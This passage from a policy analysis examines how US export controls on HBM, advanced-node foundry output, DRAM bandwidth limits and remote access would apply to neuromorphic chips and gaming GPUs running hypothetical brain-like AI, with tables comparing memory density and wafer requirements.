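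Three companies make most of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US. That makes HBM easier to control than a product with dozens of suppliers. BIS added it to the control list in December 2024, though Chinese memory makers are developing their own.

### The HBM threshold

The HBM control is paragraph .c of ECCN 3A090, the entry for AI chips. Under the definition in the eCFR, an exporter calculates:

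memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

Exporting memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to China, Macau or other destinations under a US arms embargo requires a licence, unless an exception applies. The rule covers any DRAM above that threshold, even if it doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid the requirement by slightly changing the design and renaming it.

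The table applies the formula to two kinds of DRAM and, for comparison, to two kinds of on-chip memory.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | GB per second per mm² | Covered by 3A090.c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM3 stack | 819 GB/s | about 110 mm² | 7.4 | yes |
| One memory chip on an RTX 4090 | 84 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.5 | no |
| On-chip SRAM of an H100 GPU | 33,000 GB/s | 814 mm² | 41 | no |
| On-chip memory of a Loihi 2 | 13,900 GB/s | 31 mm² | 448 | no |

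The figure in the Loihi 2 row is based on Intel's bandwidth figure for Hala Point, divided by its 1,152 chips. It is more than 200 times the threshold and 60 times the density of HBM3. But Loihi 2's memory isn't DRAM and is part of the processor, so 3A090.c doesn't apply to it. SpiNNaker2 does use external DRAM, but only at 3.2 GB per second through each of two interfaces. At that speed, a memory package would have to be smaller than 1.6 mm² to exceed the threshold.

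BIS couldn't fix this just by extending the same threshold to on-chip memory, because nearly every modern computer and phone would exceed it. An ordinary processor core that reads 64 bytes from its cache four billion times per second gets 256 GB per second from a few square millimetres of silicon. A workable rule would also need a minimum capacity.

### Memory packaged with a processor

Paragraph .c excludes products that combine HBM and logic in one package if their "dominant function" is processing. This makes sense for a GPU, because its total processing performance (TPP) already brings it under 3A090.a or .b. HBM attached only to a memory controller chip remains covered.

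The exclusion leaves a gap for neuromorphic processors. Suppose a company packaged four HBM3 stacks with the 800 mm² chip imagined earlier, which has a TPP of about 137 by the synaptic method. The stacks would supply 3.3 TB per second and could easily hold the 10 GB that Byrnes first estimated. They would need a licence for China if sold separately but not inside the package, and the processor's TPP is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold.

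The HBM also wouldn't bring the product under 4A004.z, which covers high-performance neural computers, because a note to 3A090 excludes the memory criteria from that test. The ordinary neural computer entry could still apply if the processor had learning circuits. Nobody sells such a product today, but it would suit an algorithm that needs high bandwidth and little dense arithmetic. BIS would therefore have reason to close this gap if brain-like algorithms began to work.

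### The January 2026 limit on DRAM bandwidth

BIS also uses memory bandwidth to decide how to treat licence applications. For exports from the US to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* and JD Supra both explain total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM.

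BIS set the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth so that NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X would fall within them. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. Blackwell Ultra exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 60,000 and a bandwidth of up to 8,000 GB per second. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the November 2026 rule, and none of them alters these limits or the HBM threshold.

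A chip without external memory has a DRAM bandwidth of zero, so it passes this test however fast its on-chip memory is. Groq's first chip would pass, even though it reads its SRAM at up to 80 TB per second, 12 times the limit. It still needs a licence, because its peak of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 6,000. The bandwidth limit doesn't matter for Loihi 2, because the chip's TPP is too low for 3A090.

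A chip that meets both limits must also satisfy other conditions to get the easier review. The exporter has to certify that shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half the number sold for use in the US, and that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment. The policy also covers only chips that were commercially available in the US when the rule came out, so a neuromorphic chip launched later with a TPP high enough to need a licence wouldn't qualify for the easier review.

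### From scarce memory to scarce wafers

A company that avoids HBM by storing weights on the chip has to buy much more silicon. The table converts the storage estimates into 300-millimetre wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips, each with an area of about 70,700 mm². The figures assume one byte per weight on the neuromorphic chips and exclude losses from faulty chips and waste at the wafer's edge.

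| Storage needed | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2, on-chip memory | RTX 4090 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 GB | 3 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 12.5 TB | 340 | 1,300 | 4.5 |
| 100 TB | 2,700 | 10,000 | 36 |

The RTX 4090s would also need separate DRAM, and 100 TB of it would take another 30 to 40 wafers. Even so, storing 100 TB in Loihi 2 chips would take more than 30 times as much silicon as storing it in RTX 4090s.

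Whether this makes wafers an effective control point depends on how many machines someone wants to build. A large factory can process the 2,700 wafers for one brain-sized machine in a few days, so building one would hardly strain the supply. A thousand such machines, each storing its own weights, would take 2.7 million wafers, about a fifth of what TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, shipped in 2024.

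If Byrnes is right about 10 GB, a thousand copies would take only about 260 wafers, so wafers would be no more of an obstacle than memory.

The January policy already requires exporters to certify that making chips for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. This condition would be hard to meet for a machine that needed so much silicon, but it applies only to exporters who need a licence.

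### The foundry presumption

Most chip designers have no factory. They send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, and a separate company often packages and tests the chips. BIS therefore made foundries and packaging companies responsible for checking what they produce. The rule dates from 16 January 2025, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and appears in Note 1 to 3A090.a.

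Under this rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres if the manufacturing process is at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or uses non-planar transistors. Unless the company overcomes the presumption, it must meet all the licence requirements for such chips. The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else, so a designer who exports finished chips classifies them by their actual TPP and performance density.

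The note gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and these are below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same about the transistor count.

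For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text doesn't mention 2028, so read literally it would bring the limit back to 30 billion for that year.)

On-chip memory counts toward the transistor limit but not toward TPP. An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so 30 billion transistors can store at most 5 billion bits, or 625 MB, and 40 billion can store at most 833 MB. In practice a chip would hold much less, because it also needs processors and wiring.

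Loihi 2 has about 2.3 billion transistors, according to Intel, far below the limit. The hypothetical chip with 26 times as much circuitry would have about 60 billion, so a foundry would have to presume that it fell under 3A090.a despite its low TPP. Only an approved designer could overcome that presumption by reporting the TPP, so the outcome would depend more on who designed the chip than on what it could do.

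The limit applies to each package, and neuromorphic machines consist of many small ones. Sixteen packages with 625 MB each could hold 10 GB, and 160,000 could hold 100 TB. A GPU designer could also get around the rule by dividing a machine into small chips, but would lose speed when data travels between them. Neuromorphic designers already accept that loss. Hala Point has 2.6 trillion transistors in total, but none of its chips comes near the limit.

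Chips made on older processes covered by the rule stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors even more easily. IBM's NorthPole, made on a 12-nanometre process, fits 22 billion transistors into about 800 mm². That is close to the largest area that standard equipment can pattern as one chip, so a single chip made on this process could hardly reach the limit.

The method for estimating transistors may also undercount them in chips that are mostly SRAM. A foundry can multiply the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, which the note warns may greatly overstate the true count. But TSMC's 5-nanometre SRAM, at 0.021 square micrometres per cell, has about 286 million transistors per square millimetre, while the usual density figures for that process describe logic and are below 180 million. A foundry that used a logic figure for a memory-filled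 chip could underestimate its transistors by a third. For borderline cases, the note lets foundries estimate the count from the design file instead, which would avoid this error.

### Who can still use the transistor limit

In November 2026, BIS closed the two transistor-count routes to many designers. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers can no longer use them if they or their ultimate parent companies are based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into pieces below the limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

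The size of the chip no longer matters for these designers. If a Chinese university sent a foundry in Taiwan a design as small as Loihi 2 for an advanced process, the foundry would have to presume that the chip fell under 3A090.a. It would then need a licence to ship the chips to China, and BIS would presume denial, because the January policy eased the review only for exports from the US. This is the broadest US control on neuromorphic chips described so far, and it doesn't require measuring synaptic operations.

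The control is indirect, though, and catches many harmless products. A start-up in Singapore designing a tiny spiking chip for hearing aids on a 12-nanometre process would face the same presumption. It would need approval as a designer, or its foundry would have to follow the rules for data-centre AI chips. According to 이, small design companies without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes.

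Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries can get authorised status more easily. They qualify if they have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country and agree to give their foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS. This automatic status was due to end in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for full approval keep the status, and they lose it 180 days after applying.

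### Chips from older factories

A designer can avoid the presumption by using an older process. SpiNNaker2 and Darwin 3 are 22-nanometre chips, and Peking University's phase-change chip uses a 40-nanometre process. SpiNNaker2's transistors are also planar, so it meets neither condition for the presumption. A foundry could make any number of these chips without having to count their transistors.

SpiNNaker2 chips would take about four times as many wafers as Loihi 2 chips to store the same weights, but their wafers come from older factories and cost several times less. The total manufacturing cost might therefore be similar.

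Lower speed might not matter much either. The seven million SpiNNaker2 chips needed to hold 100 TB could perform 1.3 × 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second, more than 100 times Cannell's estimate for a brain. They would be fast enough unless communication between them slowed them severely.

Extending the presumption to 22 or 28 nanometres would cover a vast number of ordinary chips for cars, appliances and phones. It also wouldn't stop production in China, where foundries already make chips at these sizes in large quantities. US controls on advanced manufacturing would therefore give much less leverage over neuromorphic chips than over GPUs, if a brain-like algorithm could run on chips made with older processes.

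### Renting a machine instead of buying one

A company can also use chips located in another country without importing them. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the November 2026 rule narrows this exemption without ending it.

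The new rule applies only to hardware that already falls under 3A090 or related entries, and it does not cover HBM, as Morrison Foerster notes. Neuromorphic chips with low TPP scores therefore fall outside it.

If Loihi 2 falls under 4A004, sending a Hala Point to Beijing requires a licence. But a Chinese company could apparently rent the same machine in a third country without triggering the November rule, because the rule doesn't cover ordinary neural computers. Controls on remote access and physical shipments therefore still differ for neural computers, although BIS described the rule as bringing the two into line.

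### If ordinary GPUs are enough

The memory and manufacturing rules matter much less if Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run a brain-like AI. An RTX 4090 contains no HBM, and its memory bandwidth is less than a sixth of the January limit. The existing definition covers new exports of the card, but a better definition wouldn't recover the roughly 130,000 cards that people had bought by early 2023, months before BIS changed its measure to TPP.

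Smaller cards aren't covered even when new. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,100, and gaming products below 4,800 are exempt. The card's 16 GB of memory would hold Byrnes's original 10 GB, and it could read all 10 GB about 70 times per second. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then have to control ordinary gaming PCs, and the change still wouldn't cover cards people already own.

The November rule applies to some chips after they are sold. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers a later change of use, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

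That helps only with large concentrations of chips. If one card can run a brain-like AI, a data centre just under the threshold could supply a Chinese company with about 2,270 copies, each working at human speed. The number falls to about 450 if each copy needs five cards, and to four if each needs 520, as in Cannell's case with one bit per synapse. If each needs 4,200 cards, a data centre under the threshold could not run even one copy.

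The two possibilities leave regulators with different problems:

| | Neuromorphic chips are necessary | GPUs are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable hardware today | tens of thousands of chips, mostly in research centres | hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, many in private homes |
| Coverage by present rules | patchy, and mainly as neural computers | RTX 4090 covered, smaller gaming cards exempt |
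| Effect of a better definition | could control large machines before they become common | could limit only new sales |
| Hardest task | measuring capability and dealing with older factories | finding cards that have already been sold |

Regulators would have more time if the algorithms needed neuromorphic chips, because someone would first have to manufacture thousands or millions of the chips, and BIS could change its definitions in the meantime. China's own factories limit what those changes could achieve, but the new definitions would at least apply to hardware that doesn't exist yet.

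If GPUs are enough, the trained AI would be scarcer than the hardware. A file of 10 to 100 GB fits on a memory card, and anyone who had it could run it on a PC. The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, but the November rule removed it. The entry probably wouldn't have covered a brain-like AI, because its threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Thirty years of experience at Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold.
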